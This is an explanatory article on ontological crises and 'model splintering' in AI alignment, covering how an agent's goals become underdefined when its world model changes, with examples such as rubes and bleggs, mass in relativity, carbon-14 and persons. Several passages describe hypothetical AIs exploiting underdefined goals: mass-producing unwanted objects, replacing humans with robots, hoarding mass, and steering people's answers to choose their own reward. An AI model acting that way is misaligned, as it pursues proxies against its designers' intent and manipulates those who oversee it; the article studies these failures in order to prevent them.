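# Safe transitions when an agent's world model changes or leaves its goals underdefined

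## Why an agent's goals depend on its model of the world

An artificial agent that plans ahead uses a model of the world to predict what its actions will do, and its designers usually state its goal in that model's terms. If the agent moves to a better model, the old terms may have several conflicting interpretations in the new one, or none. Researchers in AI alignment, which studies how to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, have written about this problem since at least 2011.

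*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives an early example. Suppose an agent knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a room at a particular temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, so the designers can write a rule that takes the motion of the atoms in the room and returns a score for how well the goal is being met. Then the agent adopts quantum physics because it predicts better. Atoms are not among the basic objects of a quantum model, and the agent's version may not refer to them at all. The rule still needs the motion of the atoms as its input, but nothing in the new model supplies it.

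The agent may predict the room better than before, including the thermometer readings. Quantum theory has its own account of temperature, and a physicist can recognise it as the successor to the old concept because they know what the old word was for. The agent has only the rule, so someone, or some procedure, has to connect that rule to the new model before the agent can plan towards its goal again. De Blanc calls this situation an *ontological crisis*.

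### Models, features and goals

A *world model*, or model, is whatever an agent uses to predict. Stuart Armstrong's *Technical model refinement formalism* gives it three parts: a set F of features, a set E of environments, and a probability distribution Q that links the features to one another. A *feature* is a property by which situations in the model differ, such as colour, temperature or "is a person". The environments are the situations in which the model applies.

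In the ideal gas law, for example, the features are the pressure, volume, temperature and amount of a gas, and the range is ordinary conditions, since the law fails at extreme ones. Q gives the law's predictions, where Q(E₁ | E₂) is the probability that a situation belongs to the set E₁ given that it belongs to E₂, such as the probability that the pressure lies in a certain band given the other three quantities. The definition deliberately uses "prediction" broadly, to include inferences about the past and laws that relate several properties at one moment.

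The *ontology* of a model is the kinds of things and properties it contains, apart from its probabilities. Two forecasters who disagree about how likely rain is tomorrow can share an ontology of fronts, humidity and pressure. De Blanc uses "model" and "ontology" interchangeably, but the distinction is useful because a working agent revises its probabilities constantly and its ontology perhaps rarely.

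The features in a model depend partly on what its user is trying to do. In *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, which Armstrong published in August 2026, a doctor out walking sorts rocks by whether they are pretty or boring, or by whether they block the path. A geologist on the same walk has far more features for rocks and, presumably, fewer for diseases. Armstrong argues that goals also depend on the model, because they refer to its features. "Make money" and "save lives" refer to money and lives, which are features in somebody's model, and a complete list of the particles in a bank would not have an entry for money. Many such features are composite. Armstrong argues in *Reward splintering for AI design* that most descriptive labels cover a collection of features that usually occur together, and that the labels work well only while those features keep occurring together.

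A goal is commonly written as a *utility function*, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is, or as a *reward function*, which does the same during training to guide what the system learns. De Blanc's utility function is a map U: O₀ → ℝ, where O₀ is the agent's original ontology and ℝ is the set of real numbers, so it gives every state in O₀ a score. A state in a new ontology O₁ is not a valid input to U, so it has no score.

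Designers could avoid an ontological crisis by keeping the agent in the ontology they gave it, but de Blanc objects that an agent with a fixed ontology is not very powerful. A designer who writes a utility function by hand has to understand the states it scores, which is normally true for an ontology the designer built but may well not be for one the agent learned from experience. The natural plan is therefore to write the goal in an ontology people understand and then let the agent upgrade, but that upgrade causes the crisis. An agent whose goal mentions only its own sensory inputs would avoid the crisis, since the set of possible inputs does not change. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who built the agent care about the outside world, and sensor readings are only a proxy for it.

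In a 2022 interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong suggested that one way to think about growing capability is as a changing and presumably improving world model, which gives the agent more influence over the world. He expects the result to go badly wrong if the model improves while the goals keep their naive original definitions. On this view, model change is a large part of becoming more capable, rather than a rare event like a revolution in physics.

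### Learning within a model and changing the model

Most learning doesn't change an agent's goal. The agent in the room notices a draught, raises its probability that a window is open and turns up the heating. Its features stay the same, and its rule for scoring temperatures still applies to every situation it can imagine. *Model change*, by contrast, alters the features or the range of situations the model covers.

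The boundary between changing models and updating within one can be blurred. De Blanc separates an agent's uncertainty about which model is correct from its uncertainty about which state the world is in, given a model. He then remarks that one might want to abolish the distinction by using a single very large model, assigning utilities to only some of its states, and having the agent generalise to the rest. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power, weighs every computable explanation of its inputs. As evidence for quantum physics comes in, AIXI moves probability from programs that reproduce classical observations to programs that reproduce quantum ones. This is an ordinary update, and no step in the algorithm marks the point at which atoms stopped being basic. It is therefore always possible to describe an agent so that its ontology never changes.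 That description doesn't help specify the goal, because someone still has to work out what "temperature" refers to in the newly favoured programs.

Model changes also come in several kinds, and they do not all threaten a goal to the same degree.

A new model may draw *finer distinctions*. The ideal gas law treats all gases alike. The van der Waals equation adds a feature, the volume taken up by the molecules themselves, so its predictions differ from gas to gas. An agent that used to represent only a litre of gas at standard temperature and pressure can now distinguish a litre of nitrogen from a litre of oxygen. If its goal is about temperature, it can ignore the extra feature. But if its goal is to keep a diver's tank full of gas, the goal may now be underdefined, because the designers had air in mind and the wording does not specify which gas to use.

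A change of world model may add *new kinds of object*. When physicists joined electromagnetism to Newtonian mechanics, they added charges and fields and kept the existing masses and forces. After such an addition, an agent can still evaluate its old goal, but the goal gives no weight to some things the agent now knows it can affect. In the room, thermal radiation carries heat without being the motion of any atom, so it is unclear whether the agent should count it. More troubling additions may come from technology rather than physics. Armstrong lists uploads (minds copied into computers), hive-minds and mixtures of humans and language models, and asks what "prevent human suffering" would mean for them.

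The room example involves a harsher kind of change, in which the new model replaces the basic entities of the old one. A slide in Armstrong's talk *“Generalised” models* lists the sequence in physics: Aristotle's elements and celestial spheres, then force and mass, then curved space-time, then the operators and infinite-dimensional spaces of quantum theory. Successive entries do not translate exactly. Armstrong notes in *Generalised models* that physicists moved from Newton to relativity because the two agree approximately in low-energy situations and relativity is more accurate where they diverge. An agent that uses this agreement to carry a goal across has good guidance in familiar conditions, but much less in the extreme conditions that only the new model lets it plan for.

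Finally, the features can stay the same while the range of situations the agent faces widens. Suppose the rule for temperature averages the kinetic energy of the atoms in a chamber, and an agent that has only dealt with chambers full of air is put in charge of one that a pump can empty completely. The agent needs no new physics, but an average over zero atoms is undefined, so the goal has a gap that nobody had reason to notice before.

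Changes of the same kind can differ in how dangerous their outcomes are. Armstrong tried to rank these dangers in an informal typology of AI ontology crises, which the forum index *Ontological Crisis* lists under 13 October 2011. He sorted crises by how well the agent still understands the world afterwards, and then by how much of its utility function survives. At one extreme, the world becomes incomprehensible to the agent. He thought this harmless, and also very unlikely because the agent's own observations and deductions brought on the crisis. If the agent understands the world but its utility function is so scrambled that nothing it does affects the score, he rated the danger low and expected the agent to become catatonic. If the function is alien but the agent can still affect the score, he rated the danger very high, though people might notice how bizarre its aims have become. He gave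 the highest rating to a milder case, in which the utility function resembles the old one plus a lot of noise, because the agent would still look roughly right. With only a little noise, he lowered the rating to "high" because some built-in precautions might still work.

That ordering is useful mainly as a warning that a goal that survives a model change nearly intact can be worse than one that survives only in fragments. Its two reassuring entries look weaker. Readers objected at the time that an agent with almost no influence over its score might gather resources on the slim chance of finding some, rather than fall idle. Parts of the system, such as a memory manager, might also keep pursuing their own narrow objectives with nothing directing them. Armstrong based the ratings on informal reasoning about imagined agents and offered no measurements.

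### Unfamiliar situations without a new model

A machine-learning system is *out of distribution* when it meets situations that differ statistically from those in its training. Armstrong has used the phrase to introduce the whole problem, but in 2020 one reader of his work thought the link much too loose. The reader's counterexample was a classifier that labels pictures as cats or dogs. Engineers train it only on black cats and white dogs, and it learns to go by colour. When it then meets a white cat, it is out of distribution and will presumably answer "dog", but it still has the same features and the same probabilities connecting pictures with labels. The reader proposed that going out of distribution happens to a system, while a change of model is something a learning system does to itself. The reader added that in most deep neural networks the set of features never changes, because all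 the learning goes into the parameters.

How sharp the contrast is depends on what counts as the classifier's range. If the range is every possible picture of that size, the white cat was always inside it and only the training was narrow. If the range is the kind of picture that appeared in training, the white cat widens it, and the case becomes the last kind of model change described above. Armstrong's three-part definition allows either reading, but he tends towards the second, since he wants an AI to compare its current model with a model of its training environment.

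Armstrong replied to the objection by asking why the distinction mattered, since lessons from handling one situation may apply to the other. The reader answered that it matters for prevention, because engineers can keep a system from going out of distribution by improving its surroundings or having it detect when they change, but they have to alter the learning system to prevent harmful model changes. The reader agreed that once either problem has occurred, the remedies might be much the same, such as switching the agent off. Armstrong said he was more interested in remedies that an agent could apply itself while still running.

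Armstrong's position seems reasonable when the question is what a goal means, because in both cases training left open what should count and the system has to choose an interpretation. But the difference between the cases matters for detection. A monitor that watches for new features would miss the white cat, while one that watches for unusual surroundings would miss the agent that adopts quantum physics without leaving its familiar room.

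### From ontological crises to value generalisation

De Blanc's 2011 paper treated the problem as one of translation and offered a method, which he called ad hoc, for matching the states of two simple models. He also observed that people go through ontological crises, and suggested studying how they cope. Wei Dai wrote about the human case on the same forum in December 2012.

In 2015 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, restated the problem as *ontology identification*, which means finding the things a goal is about within whatever representation an agent uses. His test case was an agent that makes as much diamond as possible. He chose this goal because "carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms" seems about as precise as a definition can be. The physics examples tend to hide how early the problem could arise. Yudkowsky argued that an agent with limited computing power would probably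 switch to a more efficient representation of diamonds long before it discovered any new physics.

In 2020, Armstrong introduced a broader term, *model splintering*, for what happens when an agent moves to a new model in which its old concepts or rewards no longer apply in one clear way. He used it for moral and social ideas as well as physical ones. He also shifted the focus from how well a model approximates a perfect description of reality to how an agent moves from one imperfect model to the next. He argued that people extend their moral ideas in this way and have no finished moral theory to approximate.

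In his August 2026 posts, Armstrong calls the skill an agent needs *value generalisation*, which means extending a value from familiar situations to new ones in a way that people would accept. He proposes a research programme to build this skill and explains why better science would not produce it as a by-product. An agent can test an empirical concept against observation and drop it if it fails. In the second part of *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, Armstrong (2026) contrasts heat, which scientists refined, with vitalism (the belief in a special life force), which they discarded. Nobody can test and discard the word "suffering" in "avoid human suffering" in this way. *Value generalisation 2*, another of the August posts, gives a more extreme example, in which an AI finds that it predicts perfectly well at the level of atoms and no longer needs the concepts "human" and "money". Dropping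 them might not harm its predictions, but a goal about humans still depends on the concept "human", and no observation will show the agent which arrangements of atoms ought to count as human.

This asymmetry rests on an argument rather than an experiment, but it is hard to see what observation could remove it. A designer therefore has to answer two separate questions, what the goal should mean in the new model and what the agent should do until that is settled. Settling it may take a long time, and the heating in the room has to be either on or off in the meantime.

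## When a goal becomes underdefined

A goal is *underdefined* if it doesn't determine how good some of the situations in the agent's current model are. Armstrong's 2020 work on model splintering includes a formal test for this. Roughly, the test is whether all the reasonable rules in the new model that agree with the old goal about familiar situations also agree with each other about unfamiliar ones. If they disagree, the old goal gives the agent no way to choose between them. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which rules count as reasonable.

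### Comparing two models

The test compares an old model M = {F, E, Q} with a new one, M∗ = {F∗, E∗, Q∗}, where F is the features, E the environments and Q the probabilities. Armstrong treats a feature as a label attached to a set of possible values. "Temperature" and "frequency of this light" are both attached to the positive real numbers, and the labels have no meaning in the mathematics. Q distinguishes the two features, since only temperature has the right relation to pressure and volume. A feature can also have several values in one situation, or none. White light, for example, has many frequencies and no height.

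M∗ is a *refinement* of M if it covers everything that M covered and is at least as good there. This has two parts:

- There is a map q from part of E∗, written E∗₀, onto E. Given a new situation in E∗₀, q returns its description in the old model. "Onto" means that every old situation corresponds to at least one new situation, so the new model covers all the old ground.
- The new predictions are at least as good once they are back in the old terms. The translated predictions are Q∗₀(E₁ | E₂) = Q∗(q⁻¹(E₁) | q⁻¹(E₂)), where q⁻¹(E₁) is the set of all new situations that q sends into E₁. Q∗₀ has to be at least as good as Q by some mixture of accuracy and simplicity, which Armstrong leaves open.

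The change from the ideal gas law to the van der Waals equation is a simple case. The finer model replaces the volume V in the ideal law with V − nb, where n is the number of moles and b is the volume that the molecules in one mole take up. (The full van der Waals equation also corrects for the attraction between molecules, which Armstrong's example leaves out.) The map q drops b. If a litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen give the same readings, q sends both to the same "litre of gas". To predict what a litre of gas will do, the finer model averages over the gases it might be. The result is at least as accurate as the ideal law, so the finer model is a refinement.

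Some refinements add no features. A physicist who models refraction with the sine of an angle instead of the angle keeps F and E but improves Q. Extending Newtonian mechanics from the Earth to the solar system keeps the features and the laws but enlarges E. On his slides, Armstrong suggests that most model changes are a refinement followed by an improvement to Q.

The definition assumes that we already have the map q. Finding q is easy in the gas example, where the new model keeps all the old features. It is most of the problem for de Blanc's agent, whose quantum model may not refer to atoms at all. The definition also excludes new models that merge situations the old one kept apart, because q gives only one old description for each new situation. Armstrong later relaxed this restriction in *Generalised models as a category*, where a relation can link one old situation to many new ones, or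 many old ones to one new one.

### Carrying a reward into the new model

Suppose the agent has a reward function R on the old environments E. A *refactoring* of R is a reward function R∗ on the new environments such that

R∗(e∗) = R(q(e∗)) for every e∗ in E∗₀.

A proposed R∗ has to give each new situation the same score that the situation's description in the old terms had. If the goal is to keep a gas at a certain pressure, the agent can carry on as before and ignore b.

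The equation places no condition on situations outside E∗₀, so two refactorings can disagree only about situations that have no counterpart in the old model. The test's result therefore depends on which situations those are. In the diver's tank example, if q sends a tank of pure nitrogen to "full tank", every refactoring has to give it the full score, and the test detects no problem even though the diver can't breathe nitrogen. If E∗₀ contains only the tanks of air that the designers had in mind, pure nitrogen is a new situation and the refactorings can differ about it.

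Armstrong does the latter in his worked examples, redescribing the training situations with the new features and treating everything else as new. This seems like the right choice, but it makes the test more demanding than it appears from the equation, because someone has to know what the training situations were like in more detail than the old model could express.

### Rubes and bleggs

Armstrong's main example borrows two invented kinds of object from Yudkowsky. Rubes are red, smooth, dark cubes, and bleggs are blue, furred eggs that glow in the dark. Suppose the world contains only rubes and bleggs, and the old reward counts red objects. The new model records whether each object is red, smooth, cubic and dark.

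On a batch of 50 rubes and 50 bleggs, counting red objects gives 50. Counting smooth objects also gives 50, as does counting cubes or dark objects. So does any mixture of the form

R∗ = α·red + β·smooth + γ·cube + δ·dark, where α + β + γ + δ = 1.

A rube has all four features and scores 1, while a blegg has none and scores 0, so every such mixture is a refactoring of the original reward.

If 20 red, furred, dark cubes are added to the batch, "count red" gives 70 and "count smooth" gives 50. In general, each new object scores 1 − β, so the total is 50 + 20(1 − β). The original hundred objects don't determine β, so this total could be any number. Four yes-or-no features allow 16 kinds of object, and the training batch contained two of them.

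The weights can also be negative. Armstrong considers an AI that has learned cube + 0.5 smooth + 0.5 dark − red. These weights still sum to 1, so the rule is a refactoring like the others, but it penalizes redness.

| Object | Count red | Count smooth | cube + 0.5 smooth + 0.5 dark − red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rube | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blegg | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red, furred, dark cube | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red, furred, glowing egg | 1 | 0 | −1 |
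| Blue, smooth, dark cube | 0 | 1 | 2 |

An AI with this rule would pass any test that used ordinary rubes and bleggs, so the mistake would stay hidden as long as the objects' features kept occurring together. Armstrong points out that the AI would even score an object correctly if it could see only the colour. In its model, red things are always smooth, dark cubes, so it would infer those features from the colour red and give the correct score of 1.

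An agent that controls production can separate them. Its own rule scores a blue, smooth, dark cube as highly as two rubes, so if it maximises its score it will fill the factory with blue cubes that nobody asked for. *Reward splintering for AI design* makes a similar point with an AI whose job is to enforce the law. During training, the law is a fixed background fact. Once the AI is powerful enough to influence the law, its own choices can make "enforce the law" diverge from what its designers wanted. Armstrong suggests extra caution in such cases.

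### New features that leave the goal intact

An agent can learn more about the world without its goal becoming underdefined. Before the odd cubes arrived, the agent in the factory had learned about shape and darkness, and its goal stayed well defined. Its new model could represent blue cubes but gave them probability zero, so all the refactorings agreed about every object it expected to encounter. The goal would also stay well defined if some rubes turned out to be reddish-purple and some bleggs bluish-purple, because counting the red and reddish-purple objects would still give the same answer as counting the smooth ones.

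A feature can also splinter while the reward does not. *Reward splintering for AI design* describes an AI that talks to people, who then click a button to show whether the conversation left them happy or disappointed. The AI gets a reward of 1 for a happy click. Suppose it starts to notice whether people were in a good mood beforehand. This helps it predict their clicks but gives it no reason to doubt that the reward is for clicks. Next it notices smiles, and finds in its training data that people who smiled nearly always clicked "happy". The reward might have been for clicks, for smiles or for some mixture, so the rewarded feature has splintered. The reward is still intact, because on the data so far whatever produces more smiles also produces more happy clicks, and vice versa. It splinters when smiles and happy clicks stop occurring together, for instance when smiling people leave without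 clicking and bored people click at random.

*Reward splintering for AI design* also describes a case where a goal becomes underdefined because familiar features appear in a new combination. An AI works as both a police officer and a social worker. In some training examples it earns a reward for making someone happy when no law is involved, and in others for enforcing the law when nobody's happiness is affected. Then it has to arrest someone, which would make that person unhappy. The training data gave each feature a clear value on its own but didn't show how to weigh one against the other.

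A new feature, such as the concept of human approval, might even help here. The AI could treat happiness and law enforcement as two things its programmers approve of, and use approval to decide the cases where they conflict. Armstrong offers this as evidence that rewards can reconverge as an agent learns more. That seems possible, but "do what the programmers approve of" is one more rule that happens to fit the data, and it could be wrong in new situations in the same way as "count smooth".

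### Why the check has to start from training

Armstrong shows that a long series of changes to an agent's model can be unsafe even if the agent checks for splintering at each step and no single step splinters its goal.

Imagine a training set in which every red object is a cube and every blue object is an egg. The wider world also contains red eggs and blue cubes. An agent that starts out seeing only colour, and learned in training to count red objects, can reach a full model of the wider world by two routes:

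- It moves into the wider world first and learns to see shape afterwards. When it moves, colour is still the only feature it has, so the one natural way to extend its reward is to go on counting red objects. When it later learns about shape, "count red" already has a clear meaning across the whole world, and it keeps that too. It has no reason to raise an alarm at either step.
- It learns to see shape while still in training, then moves. At first "count red" and "count cubes" agree about every object, so all is well. In the wider world they disagree about red eggs and blue cubes, and the agent can see that its training never settled which was meant.

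Both routes have the same start and finish, but the problem is visible only in the second. In the first, the agent couldn't see shape when it first had to generalise, and nobody ever decided that colour mattered and shape did not. Plain refactoring is transitive. If one reward function agrees with the original on the old situations, and a second agrees with the first, then the second also agrees with the original. *Natural* refactoring is not transitive, because what looks natural depends on the features available at the time.

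Armstrong concludes that an agent should check for splintering by comparing its current model directly with a model of the training environment, not with the most recent version of its reward. This matters most for an agent that learns continuously, since it could drift a long way through steps that each looked harmless.

The comparison requires the agent to go back to its training data whenever it forms a new feature. In Armstrong's example, every rube in training contained palladium and every blegg contained vanadium, although nobody had looked inside. When the agent meets rubes that contain vanadium, it can discover the conflict only by finding out what was inside the training rubes. If it kept only photographs of them, it may have no way to do this.

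### How much depends on simplicity

Without further restrictions, the definition of a refactoring has a serious flaw, because it implies that every change splinters every goal. Suppose the world contains a billion rubes and a trillion bleggs, and then one more ordinary rube appears. "Count red" is a refactoring of the old reward. "Count red, except for that new one" is also a refactoring, since it matches the old reward on all the old objects. The two give different rewards for the new rube, so the goal is underdefined. The same would happen if the new object were an exact copy of a training object, or if the only change were that a few more seconds had passed.

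Armstrong therefore considers only *natural* refactorings, which approximately agree with the old reward on the old situations and are simple to define from the new features. M∗ *splinters* R if R has no unique natural refactoring on M∗, either because no simple rule fits or because at least two fit and differ by more than a small error. He admits that "simple" and "approximately" are vague, and thinks measuring degrees of splintering would probably be better than giving a yes-or-no answer.

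*Reward splintering for AI design* proposes such a measure. It gives each candidate reward r a weight

f(r) = exp(−d(r, R) − c(r)),

where d(r, R) is how far r departs from the labelled training rewards and c(r) is how complex r is. A rule with an arbitrary exception pays for it in complexity. If c counts bits, picking out one object among a billion costs about 30 bits, which cuts the rule's weight by a factor of about ten trillion. There are a billion such rules, but together they have only about a ten-thousandth of the weight of plain "count red".

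The measure of splintering is then

Σ f(r)·m(r) − m(Σ f(r)·r),

where m(r) is the highest expected score by rule r that any course of action could achieve. The first term imagines that the agent could maximise each rule separately, and the second has it maximise their weighted mixture with a single plan. Suppose the agent can make 100 objects and gives "count red" and "count smooth" a weight of one half each. If it can make ordinary rubes, 100 rubes are best by both rules, and the measure is 50 + 50 − 100 = 0. If its materials force it to choose between red and smooth for every object, the mixture can reach only 50 and the measure is 50 + 50 − 50 = 50.

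This measure improves on the vague version because it ignores disagreements that don't affect what the agent should do. It also addresses a weakness in "approximately equal". Two rules that differ about one object in a trillion are nearly the same on average, but *Value generalisation Theory of Change* argues that an optimising AI will search the edge cases of its goal for easy ways to score well. Such an AI may mass-produce the rare object. The measure accounts for this because m(r) depends on what the agent could bring about.

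It does not remove the dependence on simplicity, because c(r) has to measure complexity in some language. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point about prediction using an invented word, "grue", which applies to things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise. "Green" is the simple term in English, but in a language that started with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", "green" would need the more complicated definition. In Armstrong's more practical example, it makes a big difference whether a model's feature is temperature or divergence from standard temperature. Because the AI in his proposal creates its own features, a rule that is short in its terms could be bizarre in human terms, and it could need pages to state a distinction that people find obvious.

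Setting the threshold is also difficult. If the standard of simplicity is loose, too many rules qualify and the alarm goes off constantly, but if it is strict, the test can miss a disaster. Armstrong imagines an AI that learns to tell happy humans from sad ones and then replaces humans with humanoid robots. The training set contained no robots, so the AI never learned to exclude them. "Count cheerful figures" is shorter than "count cheerful figures that are also living humans". If only the shorter rule passes as simple, the reward has a unique natural refactoring and so, by the definition, has not splintered.

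One reader of Armstrong's 2020 work found a case where the unnatural rule is the right one. A factory manager keeps one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors, and the sorting robot should make an exception for those two objects and leave them alone. The exception makes sense to someone who knows about visitors and displays, but a robot whose model contains only the features of rubes and bleggs has no simple way to state it.

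Armstrong's slides also list some weaknesses of the later, category-theory version: features do not fit well into it, and it leaves out improvements to Q, so transitions between models are "not so easy to understand".

Any learner that generalises from limited data has to favour some rules over others that fit equally well, so none of this is specific to Armstrong's definition. But when the learner is generalising a goal, no later observation will reveal a wrong choice. The test therefore seems more useful for warning that a goal has become underdefined than for discovering what the old goal meant, and it will sometimes miss cases.

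### Preferences people have not stated and questions they have not settled

When the test finds a conflict, the reason may be that nobody told the agent enough. Suppose the factory manager wants palladium and the red, furred cubes turn out to contain it. If the agent asks her whether to treat them as rubes, she can say yes immediately. She already had this preference, but the training examples didn't convey it.

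In other cases, people have no settled preference to convey. One of Armstrong's slides shows a red, dark, furred egg filled with vanadium, with a question mark beside it. If the factory sorts objects for their metal, the egg belongs with the bleggs. But if "rube" and "blegg" were only convenient names for two common kinds of object, there may be no further fact about which one this egg is. People can decide to put it in either bin or give it a name of its own. Armstrong expects the same to happen with moral concepts such as happiness, where the decision would matter more.

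His formalism can express the difference because the human supervisor also has a model and a reward. In the palladium case, the new model splinters the reward that the AI took from its training but leaves the manager's own reward intact. With the vanadium egg, it may splinter both. More feedback from the manager is the obvious remedy when only the AI's reward has splintered, but it isn't enough on its own when hers has too. The second part of *Value generalisation Theory of Change* argues that even unlimited observation would not be enough, because extending values involves moral choices. The agent might work out that the manager wants palladium by watching her for long enough, but it could not work out a decision that she hasn't made yet.

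Mistaking an open question for an unstated preference is dangerous because people will usually answer if asked, even if they have not yet formed a preference. The first part of *Value generalisation Theory of Change* argues that people will extend their preferences when the time comes, but that someone could always pressure or trick them into a particular answer. It adds that for some future situations, people do not yet have criteria for what would count as a trick. An AI might then steer them towards an answer without violating any of their current preferences. Even an honest summary of the options requires the AI to choose what to include, such as whether to mention insect suffering when the person may still be deciding whether it matters.

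In *Reward splintering for AI design*, Armstrong describes an AI that can ask either of two questions whose answers would imply very different rewards. If it can predict both answers, it comes close to choosing its own reward when it chooses the question. This suggests a rough test for whether the manager already had a preference. If she gives the same answer to several fair versions of a question, she probably did. If her answer changes with the wording, she may not have had one, or she may have misunderstood.

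An agent doesn't need to resolve every gap in its goal. Armstrong notes that people don't have to work out the morality of dealing with a race of willing slaves if they never meet or build one. Similarly, if workers remove every odd object before the sorting robot sees it, the robot can do its job without a complete theory of rubes. It still needs a way to handle odd objects that the workers miss and any that it could make itself.

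## Hard cases: mass, persons, honour and happiness

*Ontological Crises* (2018) points out that writers on the subject usually choose examples where it is fairly obvious how people would want to resolve the crisis. Many real concepts are harder because the new model may offer several natural successors to the old concept, or none.

Temperature seems to have exactly one successor. De Blanc's heating agent lost its goal because its rule scored the motion of atoms, but the philosopher of physics John Norton, in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces* (2010), prefers a definition that doesn't mention atoms. Two objects have the same temperature if neither changes when they come into thermal contact. In statistical physics, the quantity T plays this role. The probability of finding an object in a particular state of energy E is proportional to exp(−E/kT), where k is a constant, and two objects are in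 equilibrium exactly when they have the same T. This holds in classical and quantum physics, for radiation as well as atoms. Someone would still have to locate T in the agent's new model, but they would know what to look for.

At the other extreme, a goal may refer to something that doesn't exist. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, gives the example of an agent told to find someone's sister when that person never had one. A better model of the world won't contain anything to replace the sister, so the agent should presumably give up and report back. The concepts that people argue about mostly fall between these extremes.

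### Mass

In Newton's mechanics, a body's mass is the same for every observer, and multiplying it by the body's velocity gives its momentum. No single quantity in special relativity does both. *Rest mass*, or proper mass, is the same for every observer, but multiplying it by velocity gives the wrong momentum. *Relativistic mass* gives the right momentum but depends on how fast the body is moving relative to the observer. If m is the rest mass, v the speed and c the speed of light, the relativistic mass is

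M = m/√(1 − v²/c²).

At 10 kilometres per second, rest mass and relativistic mass differ by about half a microgram per kilogram, so Newton had no reason to distinguish them. At 80% of the speed of light, a probe with a rest mass of 1 kg has a relativistic mass of 1.67 kg. An agent told to keep the probe's mass below 1.5 kg would meet the goal if "mass" meant rest mass, but not if it meant relativistic mass.

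In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), the philosopher Hartry Field asked whether Newton's word "mass" referred to rest mass or relativistic mass. If it referred to rest mass, Newton was right that mass is the same for every observer but wrong about momentum. If it referred to relativistic mass, the reverse is true. Field concluded that there is no fact of the matter. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his view, the Newtonians' word "partially referred" to both.

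Some of what Newton wrote about mass is still true or false. On Field's account, a sentence is true if it is true on both readings of "mass", false if it is false on both, and neither if it is true on one and false on the other. "The greater a body's mass, the more force it takes to bring it from one given speed to another in a given time" is true on both. "Mass is the same for every observer" is true of rest mass and false of relativistic mass, so it is neither true nor false.

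Norton offers a possible reply, although he directs it at Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend, who held that relativity completely changed the meaning of "mass". He argues that whether a word keeps its reference depends on how many other candidates are nearby. Suppose a bag of coins weighs 51 grams and each coin weighs about 5. The bag must hold ten coins, because it can't hold 10.2. Similarly, Newton's theory and Einstein's give the Moon the same mass to within a tiny error, and Norton thinks no other property is close enough for Newton to have meant it instead. If so, Newton was talking about the same property as Einstein but had some false beliefs about it.

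This works better against Kuhn than against Field. At low speeds, rest mass and relativistic mass both match Newton's numbers within the margin of error, so there are two candidates for what he meant by "mass". A defender of Norton could add that relativistic mass is only a body's total energy divided by c², while rest mass belongs to the body itself. Einstein came to prefer rest mass too. In a letter translated in Petkov's *On Relativistic Mass*, he wrote that relativistic mass, M, has no clear definition and that it is better to use only rest mass, m. Many textbooks now do the same, but this may be a choice of more convenient vocabulary rather than a discovery about what Newton meant.

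Choosing rest mass still leaves open whether to count the rest mass of a whole system or the sum of its parts' rest masses. The two are equal in Newtonian physics, where masses simply add up. In relativity, heating a box of gas increases the rest mass of the whole, although the rest masses of the molecules stay the same. An agent that wanted to hoard mass could therefore increase the first quantity just by heating what it already had. Armstrong lists "total rest mass" as a feature that relativity splinters for this sort of reason. Hubert (2015), in *Quantity of Matter or Intrinsic Property*, finds a related ambiguity within Newtonian physics, between mass as the quantity of matter in a body and mass as a property that governs how the body moves. He argues that the first is ill-defined.

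### Carbon and open texture

Yudkowsky's diamond-making agent values carbon atoms that are each bound to four others. When it learns nuclear physics, the obvious successor to "carbon atom" is an atom whose nucleus has six protons. Most such nuclei have six neutrons, but carbon-14 has eight. It forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon, so it can be part of a diamond, but it is heavier and decays, with half of any sample turning into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. Bonding like carbon, weighing what carbon weighs and lasting indefinitely had seemed to go together, but carbon-14 has only the first property.

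A chemist would count carbon-14 as carbon because chemists classify elements by their protons, but someone who wants an heirloom to last for a million years might not. Yudkowsky argues that we can't guess what the agent would conclude without knowing more about the agent. He suggests splitting the task into two parts. The first is to work out how to carry "carbon" into the new physics as if it had only one isotope, and the second is to work out how to spot the edge cases and ask about them. Only about one in a trillion carbon atoms in nature is carbon-14, so the agent could put off the second part for a long time unless it started manufacturing carbon-14.

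The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in the 1940s that no definition of an empirical term can rule out this kind of surprise. He called this the porosity of concepts, and later *open texture*, a phrase William Kneale suggested. In one of Waismann's examples, chemists can identify gold very precisely, but their definition doesn't settle whether a substance is gold if it passes every test for gold and also gives off a new kind of radiation.

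Open texture is the possibility of new borderline cases that nobody has thought of. The word "heap" is vague in the ordinary way, because it already has borderline cases, and a rule about the number of grains would remove them. A more careful definition can't eliminate open texture, because it covers only the cases somebody has thought of. Waismann contrasted open texture with geometry, where the lengths of a triangle's three sides describe it completely. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart found the same openness in law. The drafters of a rule banning vehicles from a park presumably had cars in mind, and the wording doesn't settle whether a child's electric toy car may enter.

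Precise definitions help a designer specify a goal but don't settle every question about what to value. Defining carbon as atoms with six protons is about as precise as a definition of a physical thing can be, and someone still has to decide whether carbon-14 is worth having.

### Persons

The people we meet all have human bodies and brains. Nearly all of them can plan, feel empathy and use language, and each body has one mind that doesn't divide or merge. Chimpanzees, uploads and merged minds each have only some of these features, in different combinations.

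Suppose a designer wants to replace the word "person" with a definition in terms of mental abilities. One definition requires planning and empathy. A second also requires recursive language, in which phrases nest inside other phrases. Both include typical adults and exclude rocks and houseplants, but only the first includes chimpanzees, which Yudkowsky treats as able to plan and feel empathy but unable to use recursive language. The second also excludes newborn babies, a consequence the designer may not have noticed.

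Yudkowsky argues that more facts about chimpanzees would not settle which definition to use. Scientists could know everything about chimpanzees' brains and still disagree about how much to care about them. Rewriting a valued category in terms of its parts therefore decides a moral question, even if the person rewriting it doesn't see it that way. An engineer who picked the longer definition because it fitted the data slightly better would have decided that chimpanzees don't count.

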